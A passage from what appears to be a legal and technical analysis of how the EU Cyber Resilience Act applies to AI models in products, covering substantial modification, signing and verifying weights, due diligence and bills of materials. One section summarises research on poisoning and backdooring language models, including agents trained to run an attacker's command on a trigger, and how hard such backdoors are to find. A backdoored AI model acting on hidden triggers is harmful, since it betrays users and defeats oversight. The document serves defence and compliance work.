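Even software that meets the definition comes under the CRA if the publisher makes money from it in certain ways. Charging for the software, or for some of its features, is the obvious one. The European Commission gives less obvious examples:

- A free VPN app lets users pay for additional servers.
- A free fitness app requires users to accept the processing of their personal data for advertising.
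- A project gives security updates only to people who donate.

Donations without such conditions are unlikely to make a release commercial, as are optional paid training and consultancy. A company can pay for a new feature in somebody else's free project without turning the project into a commercial product. A non-profit organisation's free software stays outside the regulation if the organisation puts all its earnings after costs towards non-profit goals.

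Model developers often give away a model's weights and sell access to the same model on their own servers. Selling access probably does not by itself make the free release commercial. The Commission treats a free "community" version and a paid version as different products, even if their code is almost identical, and only the paid version is on the market. But if the developer releases a free desktop app that contains the model and offers to send difficult questions to a larger, paid model, the developer earns money through the app, as with the VPN, and is its manufacturer.

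A camera maker's use of a free model does not change the model's status. If ten companies build the model into products they sell, each must exercise due diligence, but the developer takes on no new duties.

### What open-source stewards owe

An organisation that publishes free software without placing it on the market may instead be an "open-source software steward". Under Article 3(14), a steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so an individual developer cannot be one. The steward must give sustained support to specific open-source software meant for commercial use and ensure that the software remains viable. A company that develops a model library for its own cameras and also publishes and maintains it free of charge would be the library's steward.

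Stewards have far fewer duties than manufacturers. Article 24 requires them to cooperate with the authorities and to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They do not have to apply a CE marking, and Article 64(10) exempts them from fines.

Their reporting duties depend on the support they give. In the draft, the European Commission distinguishes three levels:

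| Support | Must report |
|---|---|
| Non-technical help, such as branding or collecting donations | Nothing |
| Servers and other infrastructure for the project | Severe incidents |
| Engineers who work on the software | Actively exploited vulnerabilities |

An organisation that supplies both servers and engineers would have to report both kinds of event.

A platform that stores thousands of models is not ordinarily the steward of each one. Recital 19 mentions hosting software as a form of support, but to be a steward the platform would also have to ensure the viability of the particular model. The boundary is uncertain, and the Cybersecurity Coalition notes that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. If weights are not software, nobody can be a steward of weights alone.

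### When changing a model makes it a new product

Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change made after a product reaches the market that either affects the product's compliance with Part I of Annex I or changes the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The law then treats the modified product as new.

The size of the change does not matter. The European Commission considers a "remember me" button to be a substantial modification if it stores login tokens on the device and the manufacturer never assessed the risk of theft. By contrast, adding group chat to a messaging app is not one if the original assessment already covered it. The draft suggests considering whether an update:

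- opens a new route for an attack;
- makes a new kind of attack possible;
- makes a known attack more or less likely;
- changes the harm that a known attack could do.

An answer to one of these can lead the manufacturer to revisit its risk assessment, but the result depends on whether the update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not foresee. OSADL (2025), a German organisation for open-source software in industry, takes a slightly narrower view of feature updates in its FAQ, based on recital 39. It requires both a change in the product's functions, type or performance and a change in the hazard or an increase in the risk. A recital cannot narrow an article, but on either view better performance is not enough by itself.

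The consequences of a change depend partly on who makes it. Article 22 of the CRA (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*) covers anyone other than the manufacturer, importer or distributor who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market. They take on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the entire product if the change affects its cybersecurity as a whole. A camera owner who retrains the detector for their own home has no such duties, because they do not supply the camera to anyone.

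The original manufacturer's position is more controversial. VDW, the association of German machine-tool builders, argues in its *Position Paper CRA / Substantial Modifications* (2026) that Article 22 deliberately leaves the original manufacturer out, and that the manufacturer's own changes do not harm the law's aims because it must support the product anyway. The wording of Article 22 does leave the original manufacturer out, but the article only determines who becomes a manufacturer, and the original company already is one. The Commission relies on recital 41 to treat substantially modified software as newly placed on the market, and Article 69(2) applies the main duties to older products after a substantial modification, with no exemption for changes by the original manufacturer.

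The final guidance lightens those consequences. Under the draft, a substantial modification to a product from before 11 December 2027 required the manufacturer to comply with the CRA "in its entirety". Now only the modified part must comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition. The manufacturer must also reconsider the support period, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that the period does not automatically restart.

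### Whether fine-tuning is a substantial modification

CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of substantial modification. This view has some merit, because further training can change many of a model's weights at once, and nobody can tell what else has changed by reading the new file. The new training data also gives an attacker another opportunity to interfere.

However, most companies fine-tune a model before they put it into a product. The camera company is then assembling a new product, not modifying one already on the market. It is the manufacturer of the whole camera, so it does not matter whether its fine-tuning substantially modified the base model. There may not have been a product to modify, since a free open-source model is usually not on the market and bare weights are probably not software.

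Under the final guidance, a company that integrates a model is responsible for the whole product, while one that substantially modifies an existing product may be responsible for only part of it. CMS's statement that the same duties apply to both is therefore too simple. Suppose a security firm buys finished cameras, replaces their detectors with its own fine-tuned version and resells the cameras under the original brand. If the change is substantial but affects only the detector, the firm is responsible for the detector and the camera company for the rest. If the new detector can also send commands to the door locks, the change could affect the security of the whole camera.

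Fine-tuning a model in a product already on sale is a good reason to repeat the risk assessment, but it is weak evidence of what the result will be. The result depends on what the new training changed and whether the manufacturer had planned for it.

### Four changes after sale

The Commission's draft has no example of a retrained model, so the results below rest on its examples of conventional software.

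#### A retrained detector

The camera company trains its detector on more night-time pictures and sends the new weights to cameras already in use. The detector's purpose is the same, and if the original assessment covered periodic retraining from the same checked sources, the update is probably not a substantial modification. Retraining to fix a security flaw is even less likely to count as one, because security updates generally do not.

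The result could differ if the company began training on pictures that users upload. Anyone with a camera could then try to influence the detector, and an assessment that assumed a trusted supplier would not have covered that risk. Teaching the detector to identify people by name would probably also change the camera's intended purpose.

Average accuracy can hide a change in risk. Suppose the old detector found 95 of every 100 people in a test and the new one finds 97, but for people in hoods the number falls from 90 to 60. A burglar in a hood now has a 40% chance of going unnoticed, up from 10%. If the company's assessment included people trying to evade the detector, the update has made a known attack four times as likely to succeed. The company would have to reassess the risk before sending out the weights, and could not rely on the better average.

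#### A swapped base model

Next, the company replaces the model with one from another developer, fine-tunes the new model on the same images and changes nothing else. The closest example in the draft is a building controller whose maker replaces a broken wireless module with one based on a different chip. The European Commission does not regard that repair as a substantial modification if the purpose and risks stay the same. The camera company needs to exercise due diligence over the new model, but the swap does not necessarily make the camera a new product.

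Moving the detector from the camera to a remote server would probably make the camera a new product for legal purposes, unless the original assessment had foreseen the move. In the draft, the Commission gives the example of an encryption program that used to work on the user's device but starts sending every file to its maker's servers. It considers this a substantial modification even though the maker did it for security. A camera that starts sending its pictures away for analysis has changed in a similar way.

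Orrick reports that software variants with different components are distinct products. If a company sells the detector as a standalone app and offers one version with each of the two base models, it has two products to assess, although it may be able to reuse much of the paperwork.

#### A camera that keeps learning

Some products continue to train after they are sold. The camera might adjust its weights each night to ignore a particular tree or the family's dog, so after a year no two cameras would contain the same detector. If every adjustment were a substantial modification, such products would be impossible to sell.

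A better approach is to assess learning as one of the product's original functions. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer sells a monitoring system with its automatic controls switched off and later turns them on. This is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer had already assessed the controls and designed safeguards for them. The camera company could do the same for learning by limiting how much the weights can change, testing the detector after each adjustment and keeping the factory weights as a backup.

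Responsibility is harder to assign when a camera learns something outside those limits, perhaps because an intruder walks past every evening until it stops reacting. The owner has not become a manufacturer, since they have not put a modified camera on the market. It is more natural to conclude that the company's original assessment or safeguards were inadequate. If so, the company is responsible for a defect in the camera it sold, and nobody has to decide when the camera became a new product.

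#### A hosted model that its provider updates

The provider of the voice assistant's language model may replace it without asking the camera company. CMS warns that such an update can change a product's security assumptions "overnight". Yet under the draft, even a major change by a third-party provider is not a substantial modification of the product, because the service is not under the manufacturer's responsibility. If the camera company hosted the model itself, the same change would be an update to part of its own product, and the company would have to assess whether it was a substantial modification.

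The company still has to respond to the provider's update. The European Commission encourages manufacturers to have their providers tell them about changes, so that the manufacturers can revise the risk assessment, strengthen the product's own protections or find another provider. The company could ask for a contract that gives it advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one.

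The exception covers only what the provider does. If the new model can operate other devices and the camera company decides to let it unlock the front door, the company has changed its own product. The draft's closest example is a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and later can also control them. The Commission treats that change as a substantial modification.

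## Integrity protection for weights and training data

In the examples so far, either the camera company or its provider approved each change to a model. An attacker could change a model without their approval, either by altering the weights on the camera or by tampering with the data before training. Annex I's integrity requirement expressly covers altering the weights, but only its more general duties cover tampering with the data.

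### What the integrity requirement covers

Point (2)(f) of Annex I, Part I requires a product to protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against any change "not authorised by the user", and to "report on corruptions" (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law).

This requirement covers weights on a device whether or not a court classifies them as software, because it applies to data as well as to the camera's programs.

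The requirement covers data that a product stores, transmits or otherwise processes. The camera does all three with its weights. It keeps them in permanent storage, receives new ones over the internet and copies them into working memory to run the detector.

Like the other properties in point (2), integrity protection applies where the risk assessment shows it to be relevant. The camera company could hardly justify leaving it out, since anyone who can replace the detector can make the camera ignore a burglar. The assessment also affects how strong the protection must be. The *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* describe a flaw in an office printer that an attacker could use only by breaking a seal, dismantling the printer and soldering wires to its motherboard. The manufacturer may document that flaw and advise users instead of fixing it. An attack that needs the same access to an indoor camera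 might pose a similarly low risk. A camera on an outside wall is more exposed, because a burglar can take it down and put it back later.

Point (2)(f) covers only changes the user has not authorised. Owners who load a different detector onto their own cameras have authorised the change, so the company does not have to prevent it under that point. The company may have other reasons to accept only its own weights, such as closing off a route for attackers. Automatic updates are also compatible with the wording. Under Annex I, security updates should install automatically by default where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out, so a user who leaves them on has probably authorised them.

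The text does not specify who should receive a report of corruption. A warning in the owner's app and an entry in the camera's log would be a sensible way to comply. A camera that stops detecting people without warning when its weights fail a check has protected their integrity but has not reported the corruption.

### How a device can check its weights

Engineers can protect weights with the same methods they use for program code.

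#### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a very different one. Cryptographers design these methods so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

A hash is useful only if the correct value comes from somewhere the attacker cannot change. If a website lists a hash beside a download, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash as well.

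A digital signature solves this problem with two linked keys. The camera company keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every camera. To sign a file, the company calculates the file's hash and signs it with the private key. The camera calculates the hash of the file it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches. An attacker without the private key should be unable to produce a signature that passes.

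A model usually consists of several files, so the company should sign a list of all of them with their hashes. Otherwise an attacker could raise the detector's threshold in an unsigned configuration file without changing the weights. The list must also include any adapter, because an adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights or their hash. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way.

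#### Verified loading

A signature protects the camera only if the camera checks it before using the file. Engineers usually arrange the checks in a chain:

1. When the camera starts, a small program built permanently into its chip checks the signature on the start-up software.
2. The start-up software checks the operating system, which checks the camera's application.
3. The application checks the signature on the list of model files, then calculates each file's hash.
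4. If every hash matches, the application loads the model. If not, it loads a stored earlier version and reports the problem.

Developers can easily leave out the third step because weights often sit in a storage area meant for ordinary data. If they did, the camera would check its programs but not the model they run.

The camera must also run the same copy that it checked. If it checks the file in storage and then reads it again, an attacker may be able to swap the file in between. Hashing a large file can also be slow. At one gigabyte a second, a 14-gigabyte language model takes 14 seconds. Engineers can divide such a file into blocks and sign a structure of hashes that covers them all, so the program can check each block as it reads it. These checks don't protect the weights after loading, so the camera must also keep other programs out of the memory that holds them.

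#### Signed updates

Part II of Annex I requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely. The new weights need a valid signature, but an attacker could still send an old version with a known weakness, because its signature remains valid. The signed list therefore needs a version number, and the camera should refuse any version older than the one it has. The list should also name the product, so that nobody can install a doorbell's detector on the camera.

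A camera may stay in use for ten years, so the company should be able to replace its keys and signature method during that time. In June 2026 the European Commission told its expert group that those drafting standards for particular product types had agreed on how to treat cryptography and secure updates. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was then consulting on a draft advisory about update mechanisms. The expert group's minutes do not mention model weights in either case.

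In its draft guidance, the European Commission expects a product to protect itself if someone breaks into the servers that control it, for example by authenticating remote commands cryptographically, checking configuration changes, and logging abnormal behaviour or raising an alert. A camera that accepted any weights from its update server without checking a signature would not meet this expectation.

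#### File formats that cannot run code

Checking the signature before loading the file matters most with pickle files, which can carry executable code. If the program loads the file first, harmful code may run before the check. Safetensors files remove this danger because they contain no instructions, but a false length in the file's header could still make a badly written loader read or write the wrong part of memory.

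A safe format such as safetensors also doesn't protect against weights that an attacker has changed, which will load just as reliably as they would from a pickle file.

#### Weights that change on the device

If a camera adjusts its weights every night, they will no longer match the factory signature after the first adjustment. One solution is to keep the signed factory weights unchanged and store the learned changes in a separate file. After each adjustment passes its tests, the camera can seal the new file with a secret key that exists only in its chip. It can then detect changes made by anything other than its own learning program. The seal does not protect against an intruder who gradually teaches the camera to ignore them, because the learning program itself makes that change.

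### An altered weight and a poisoned label

The toy detector from earlier in the report shows what these checks can and cannot detect. Its two weights were 0.6 and −0.2. A real hash is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a much weaker one:

- Write each weight in thousandths, which gives 600 and −200.
- Start with 7. For each weight in turn, multiply the running total by 31, add the weight and keep the last three digits.

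The first weight gives 7 × 31 + 600 = 817. The second gives 817 × 31 − 200 = 25,127, so the hash is 127. The company signs this value.

Suppose an attacker with access to the camera changes the first weight from 0.6 to 0.601. The hash becomes 158, which does not match, and the camera rejects the file. (With such a weak hash, the attacker could hide the change by also setting the second weight to −0.231, which brings the result back to 127. SHA-256 exists to make that kind of adjustment infeasible.)

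Now suppose the attacker changes one label before training, without touching the camera. As in the earlier example, training then produces weights of 0.4 and 0.2, whose hash is 327. The company does not know about the changed label, so it signs 327 and sends out the file. Every camera calculates 327 and accepts the file.

| Model | Signed hash | Hash on the camera | Check | Score for a picture with measurements 1 and 2 |
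|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 127 | 127 | Passes | 0.2, no person |
| Altered on the camera | 127 | 158 | Fails | 0.201, no person |
| Poisoned before signing | 327 | 327 | Passes | 0.8, false alarm |

The camera rejects a change that would have made almost no difference and accepts a model that raises false alarms. The checks work correctly in both cases because they compare bytes, not the model's behaviour.

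"Integrity" can mean that a device loads exactly the file that someone signed, that the file comes from a source the company has good reason to trust, or that the model behaves as its maker intended, even on inputs that an attacker chooses. A signature is strong evidence that the file is unaltered, and it links the file to whoever holds the private key. It is not evidence that the keyholder is careful or honest, or of how the model behaves.

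Conventional software has the same weakness. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had inserted harmful code into a SolarWinds software product during its development, and that the company had then signed the product and distributed it to customers. Investigators could find and read the inserted code, but nobody can find a poisoned label by reading a model's weights.

### Which kind of integrity the law requires

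Point (2)(f) clearly requires the camera to protect the bytes of its weights. The better reading is that it does not apply to the training images or their poisoned label, although it does apply to reference images that the camera consults while running. Point (2) lists properties of the product, and the product can protect only data that it stores, sends or uses, but the training images were never in the camera. Point (2)(f) could conceivably cover the poisoned label, since training images are data and the camera's user never authorised the change.

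No provision expressly requires a signature or other proof of origin. In practice, however, point (2)(f) and the duty to distribute updates securely require such proof, because a camera that accepts updates over the internet cannot otherwise tell an authorised update from an attacker's file. For models and data from other organisations, origin is mainly a matter of due diligence.

Intended behaviour comes under the general duty in point (1) of Part I, to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks. This is not a duty to make the detector accurate. If the detector misses people in fog because the company had few foggy pictures, the camera is a poor product, but it has no security problem unless attackers could take advantage of the weakness. If the detector misses anyone in a red coat because somebody tampered with its training data, the camera has failed at security. The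 CRA therefore protects a model's behaviour against attackers, to the extent that the risk justifies. (Whether a backdoor also counts as a "vulnerability", which would bring in further duties, is a separate question.)

### Whether the duty reaches the training pipeline

A manufacturer could argue that the CRA does not cover its training computers and data stores. Under Recital 11, the requirements on remote processing do not oblige a manufacturer to secure its whole network. The training servers are probably not remote data processing either, and Orrick reports that the final guidance keeps the exclusion for internal systems that build and release software. The European Commission also writes in its draft that the CRA does not regulate how back-end infrastructure is "organised, staffed or operated".

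Other provisions, however, suggest that the manufacturer's obligations extend to training, since training is plainly part of developing a detector. Under Article 13, the manufacturer must ensure that it has "designed, developed and produced" the product in line with Part I, and must use its risk assessment during development and production. Annex VII requires the technical documentation to describe the production and monitoring processes and how the manufacturer validated them. A manufacturer that assesses its own product must take "all measures necessary" so that those processes ensure compliance.

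The two sets of provisions are compatible. The training server is not part of the camera, so it does not have to meet the requirements for products, but the company is still responsible for the effect of training on the camera. The Commission's remark about back-end infrastructure concerns systems that a product interacts with while in operation, when it can check the commands it receives. But a camera has no comparable way to check whether the labels used to train its weights were falsified.

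If the risk assessment identifies poisoning as a serious risk, the company must address it, and often it can do so effectively only in the training pipeline. It could restrict who can edit the images and labels, record every change and keep a hash of each version of the dataset. It could also test every new model on pictures that the labelling team cannot alter. The law does not prescribe any of these measures. Protection in the camera can also help. For example, if a simple motion sensor starts a recording whether or not the detector reports a person, an intruder who fools the detector will still be on video.

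The duty to assess risks applies to every manufacturer. Recital 51 mentions data poisoning only for high-risk AI systems, but that is a weak reason for other manufacturers to ignore the threat. The recital is better read as an example of what an assessment should cover when the product contains a model.

The certification procedure affects how closely anyone examines the training. The camera company needs a notified body, and Annex VIII offers two main procedures. In an EU-type examination, the body studies the technical documentation and tests specimens of the product. Under full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole system for design, development and testing, which gives it a more direct reason to ask who can edit the training images.

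### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The scale of the risk depends partly on how much data an attacker has to control. Researchers used to measure this as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

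The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger, and counted a 50-point rise in unpredictability as a success. The rises at the end of training exceeded 200 points.

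The result also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to what the camera company does. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. A company therefore cannot rely on a large dataset to dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

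In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's program when it met the trigger, a more dangerous result than gibberish, which is fairly harmless and easy to measure. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the web, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the data. They then trained each model further, on clean data only, to operate a computer by typing commands.

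The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command:

| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures overstate the danger of any single attempt. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each independent attempt has about a 93% chance of running it at least once in 32 attempts. However, Hu and colleagues point out that a deployed agent interacts with many users and takes many steps, so an attacker may need only one success.

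The backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data, so a manufacturer that downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean examples may still ship the backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training gradually weakened a backdoor, so the effect of later training probably varies with the method and the amount. Ordinary tests also failed to reveal the poison. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model, and they almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

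The 0.1% rate is 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. But the largest model in the newer study showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

In both studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there, which may be cheap. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If an address has expired, an attacker can buy it and supply a different picture from the one the dataset's creators saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for roughly $60, which is about 40,000 of its 400 million or so captioned images. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites this figure as evidence that web-scale poisoning is practical.

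Hashes can help with this attack. If the dataset lists a hash of each picture along with its address, a developer can reject any picture that has changed. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the hash, so the developer would lose many harmless ones.

The numbers from these language-model experiments are most relevant to the camera's voice assistant and do not carry over directly to its person detector. The experiments still show that a company should not dismiss poisoning of the detector merely because an attacker could reach only a tiny share of the data.

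### Whether a buyer can find a backdoor

A company that downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data, and it has no clean copy for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a defender in that position can discover. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, while others labelled harmful messages as safe or became hostile in tone. The defender knew which kind of behaviour to look for but not the trigger.

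Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to search for a backdoor's trigger never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but these did not help identify the planted one. A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. It added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared.

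That success is less encouraging than it sounds because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, whereas a buyer would have to guess it. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, which is feasible for a small model. But those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and a trigger can be a whole phrase. It can also be a topic, as in the models whose output turned negative whenever a particular person came up.

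Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They did find that some poisoned models became unusually easy to manipulate in general. A buyer who sees this warning sign has good reason to reject the model, but a model without it may still contain a backdoor.

### Due diligence on other people's models and data

Read literally, Article 13(5) requires due diligence only for components, so it may not cover bare weights, which are probably not software. The images the camera company bought fit the definition of a component even less, because the company never builds them into the camera.

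This gap has little practical effect, because the risk assessment must still cover anything that could make the camera insecure. A company that checked a downloaded software library but not a downloaded detector would struggle to defend its assessment. It makes sense to apply the same standard of care to weights and datasets as to software libraries, whatever their legal classification.

#### What the Commission expects

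The company first has to decide what the camera needs from the detector. It might need a file that cannot run code, a publisher the company can identify, and reliable detection of people who try to hide. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, evidence that a component meets such needs can come from the supplier's documents or the manufacturer's own tests.

The amount of checking depends on the risk. The *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* suggest a range of actions and do not require all of them in every case. A manufacturer may use a component that has no CE marking. Most of the suggested checks suit conventional software better than weights:

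| Suggested check | What it can show about downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Look for a CE marking | Usually nothing, since free models and bare weights will rarely have one |
| Review past security updates | Whether the publisher maintains the model, but not whether the weights are sound |
| Search vulnerability databases | Known flaws in the software that loads the model, but not an undiscovered backdoor |
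| Analyse the software packages inside | Known packages in any code supplied with the model, but nothing about the numbers |
| Carry out security tests | Harmful code in the file, or bad behaviour on the inputs tested |
| Assess the supplier's own security | How easily somebody could have tampered with the model before release |
| Isolate the component | Nothing about the weights, but it limits the harm if they are bad |

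The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) advises buyers to treat unmaintained components as a higher risk. The rule also makes sense for models, because if someone discovers a backdoor in an abandoned model, no publisher will retrain it.

#### Malicious files and the limits of scanners

Harmful code in a model file is easier to find than harmful weights. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and found 91 malicious models and nine datasets whose loading scripts contained malicious code. Only about one model in 7,700 was malicious, but a single such file can give an attacker control of a developer's computer, and with it access to the training data and perhaps the signing key.

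Scanners check a file for suspicious instructions without running it, but attackers can adapt their files to avoid detection. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner had not flagged. The files were deliberately malformed, and the scanner could not process them properly, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the error. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's developers fixed the flaw.

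A clean scan therefore means only that the scanner recognised nothing harmful. The camera company would do better to accept only formats that cannot contain code. If it has to use a pickle file, it can open the file on an isolated computer and convert the weights to a safer format. Neither precaution protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

#### Checking a downloaded model

The company should next confirm where the file came from. If the publisher signs its models, the company can check the signature. If not, it can record the hash of the version it downloaded and reject any file with a different hash. This prevents someone from quietly replacing the model later, but the company still has to trust the first download.

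The company can then test the detector on its own pictures, including people in unusual clothes, in poor light and partly behind objects. These tests may reveal a crude backdoor or a general weakness, but they are unlikely to reveal a trigger the testers never thought of, such as one particular badge on a jacket. The experiments on language models give no reason to think that good average results rule out such a trigger.

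Due diligence therefore cannot prove that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. The CRA requires security appropriate to the risks, so it does not require such proof. For a model that triggers a home camera's alerts, a known publisher, a safe format, thorough tests and an independent motion sensor may be enough. For a model that can unlock a door, the company might reasonably train its own on data it controls.

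#### Checking a bought dataset

A dataset is easier to inspect than a model because people can look at the pictures, but the number of pictures makes this difficult. Suppose the camera company buys a million labelled images, and an attacker has given 250 of them false labels. If its staff check 1,000 images at random, they have only about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 12,000. These figures assume that staff recognise every false label they see. If the attacker instead added a small mark to correctly labelled pictures, staff might miss the tampering even in the pictures they check.

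Random checks are therefore good for measuring a dataset's general quality but poor at finding a targeted attack. The company is more likely to find an attack if it asks a second supplier to label some of the images and investigates any disagreements. It can also train one detector with a supplier's images and another without them, then look for images on which the two give different results. A hash from the supplier will confirm that the images arrived unaltered, but not that the labels were correct when sent.

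It also helps to record which dataset versions went into each model. If the supplier later admits that an intruder had access to its labels in March, the company can identify the affected detectors and retrain them.

#### Attestations for open-source components

A small manufacturer cannot do many of these checks, and every manufacturer that uses the same free model would have to repeat them. Article 25 of the CRA allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which manufacturers could use as evidence of due diligence. In June 2026 the Commission called this work a priority and was waiting for a consultant's final report. An attestation could confirm that a project protects its signing keys and controls who can change its files. To be useful for models, it would also need to cover where the training data came from and who could edit that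 data.

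## Listing models and datasets in a bill of materials

People can check where a model or dataset came from only if someone kept a record. The CRA requires manufacturers to keep one such record, a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a car maker that lists the parts in each vehicle can find every car with a faulty brake. A software maker can use an SBOM to find every product that contains a faulty library. It is less clear whether an SBOM must include models and datasets.

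### What the SBOM must cover

Article 3(39), in the text on EUR-Lex, defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a formal record of the "details and supply chain relationships" of the components in a product's software. Under Annex I, Part II, point (1), manufacturers must identify and document a product's vulnerabilities and components, partly by drawing up an SBOM. The SBOM must be in a "commonly used and machine-readable format" and cover at least the "top-level dependencies".

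A dependency is software that another program needs. The camera's application needs a runtime to run the detector, so the runtime is a top-level dependency of the application. The runtime needs a mathematics library, which is one level down, so the SBOM may leave it out.

This minimum can miss serious flaws. One example is Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021 and affected a widely used logging library. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. For many of those projects, a list of top-level dependencies would not have included it. However, the general duty to document components is not limited to the top level, so a manufacturer whose SBOM lists only top-level dependencies arguably still has to know what lies beneath them.

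Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs. Several groups may nevertheless see one:

- A market surveillance authority can demand it with a reasoned request, if the authority needs it to check compliance.
- A notified body receives it with the technical documentation.
- Authorities can request the SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how far the EU depends on particular software, especially open-source software. They may share only anonymised totals with the group that coordinates enforcement between countries.
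- Users can see it if the manufacturer chooses to share it, in which case the instructions must explain where to find it.

A company that buys a component for its own product has no express right to the component's SBOM. But under Annex II, the seller must provide whatever information the buyer needs to meet the essential requirements and complete its own documentation. That information could include much of what the SBOM contains.

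Article 13(24) allows the European Commission to specify the format and elements of an SBOM, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Its draft guidance has no section on SBOMs, and the January 2026 edition of the *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* has no question about them.

### Whether the list must include a model

The argument against listing models is that an SBOM covers components, and a file that contains only numbers is probably not a component. Annex I supports this reading. Its integrity requirement expressly protects data as well as programs, but its SBOM requirement mentions only vulnerabilities and components, which suggests that the legislators left data out deliberately.

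The argument for listing models and datasets starts from the purpose of an SBOM. Recital 77 says an SBOM helps manufacturers and users track newly discovered vulnerabilities, and it stresses the danger of vulnerable third-party components. A downloaded model with a backdoor presents much the same danger as a downloaded library with one.

Some official language also treats models as software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) wrote guidance with the Commission on SBOMs for AI, which describes a model's name as the name of "a software component". This is weak evidence about the CRA, because the guidance creates no legal requirements and the phrase looks like a leftover from guidance on ordinary software. The guidance also defines a model's hash as the hash of an "executable" file, then gives the weights as an example.

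The literal reading is probably right for files that contain only numbers. But leaving the detector out of the SBOM would save the company little work. Article 13(7) requires manufacturers to systematically document the relevant cybersecurity aspects of their products, including relevant information from third parties. The risk assessment must cover the detector too. The company therefore has to record the detector somewhere, and an SBOM is convenient because programs can search it.

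The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by using its power to specify the SBOM's elements through an implementing act. Such an act can fill in the details of a regulation but cannot widen it, so the Commission might not be able to use one to classify weights as components. It would be safer to require the entry for a runtime to identify the models the runtime loads, as one of that component's "details".

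### Whether a dataset can be "included"

The bought images are harder to fit into the definition. They were used to train the detector, but the camera contains none of them. Cameras already sold would work exactly as before if the company deleted every image, whereas removing the runtime would stop detection. In the ordinary sense of the words, the camera includes and depends on the runtime but not the images.

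A better argument for listing the images relies on the phrase "supply chain relationships" in the definition. If the detector is a component, its supply chain includes the company that supplied the images, so a complete record of the detector might have to mention the images. However, the phrase could equally mean only relationships between components, and a collection of images is not a component. The explicit minimum of top-level dependencies does not cover the images either, because the finished camera does not depend on them. The CRA therefore probably does not require the company to list its training data.

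The literal reading leads to some odd results:

| Item | In the product? | Must the SBOM list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime that runs the detector | Yes | Yes |
| Detector stored as numbers only | Yes | Probably not, unless weights are software |
| Detector stored with a list of operations, as in ONNX | Yes | Arguably, since the file contains instructions |
| Original model, if fine-tuning changed all its weights | No | At most as the detector's origin |
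| Original model, if an adapter modifies it | Yes | Same answer as for the detector |
| Images used for training | No | Probably not |
| Reference images of couriers' uniforms | Yes | Probably not, because they are not software |
| Language model on another company's servers | No | No |
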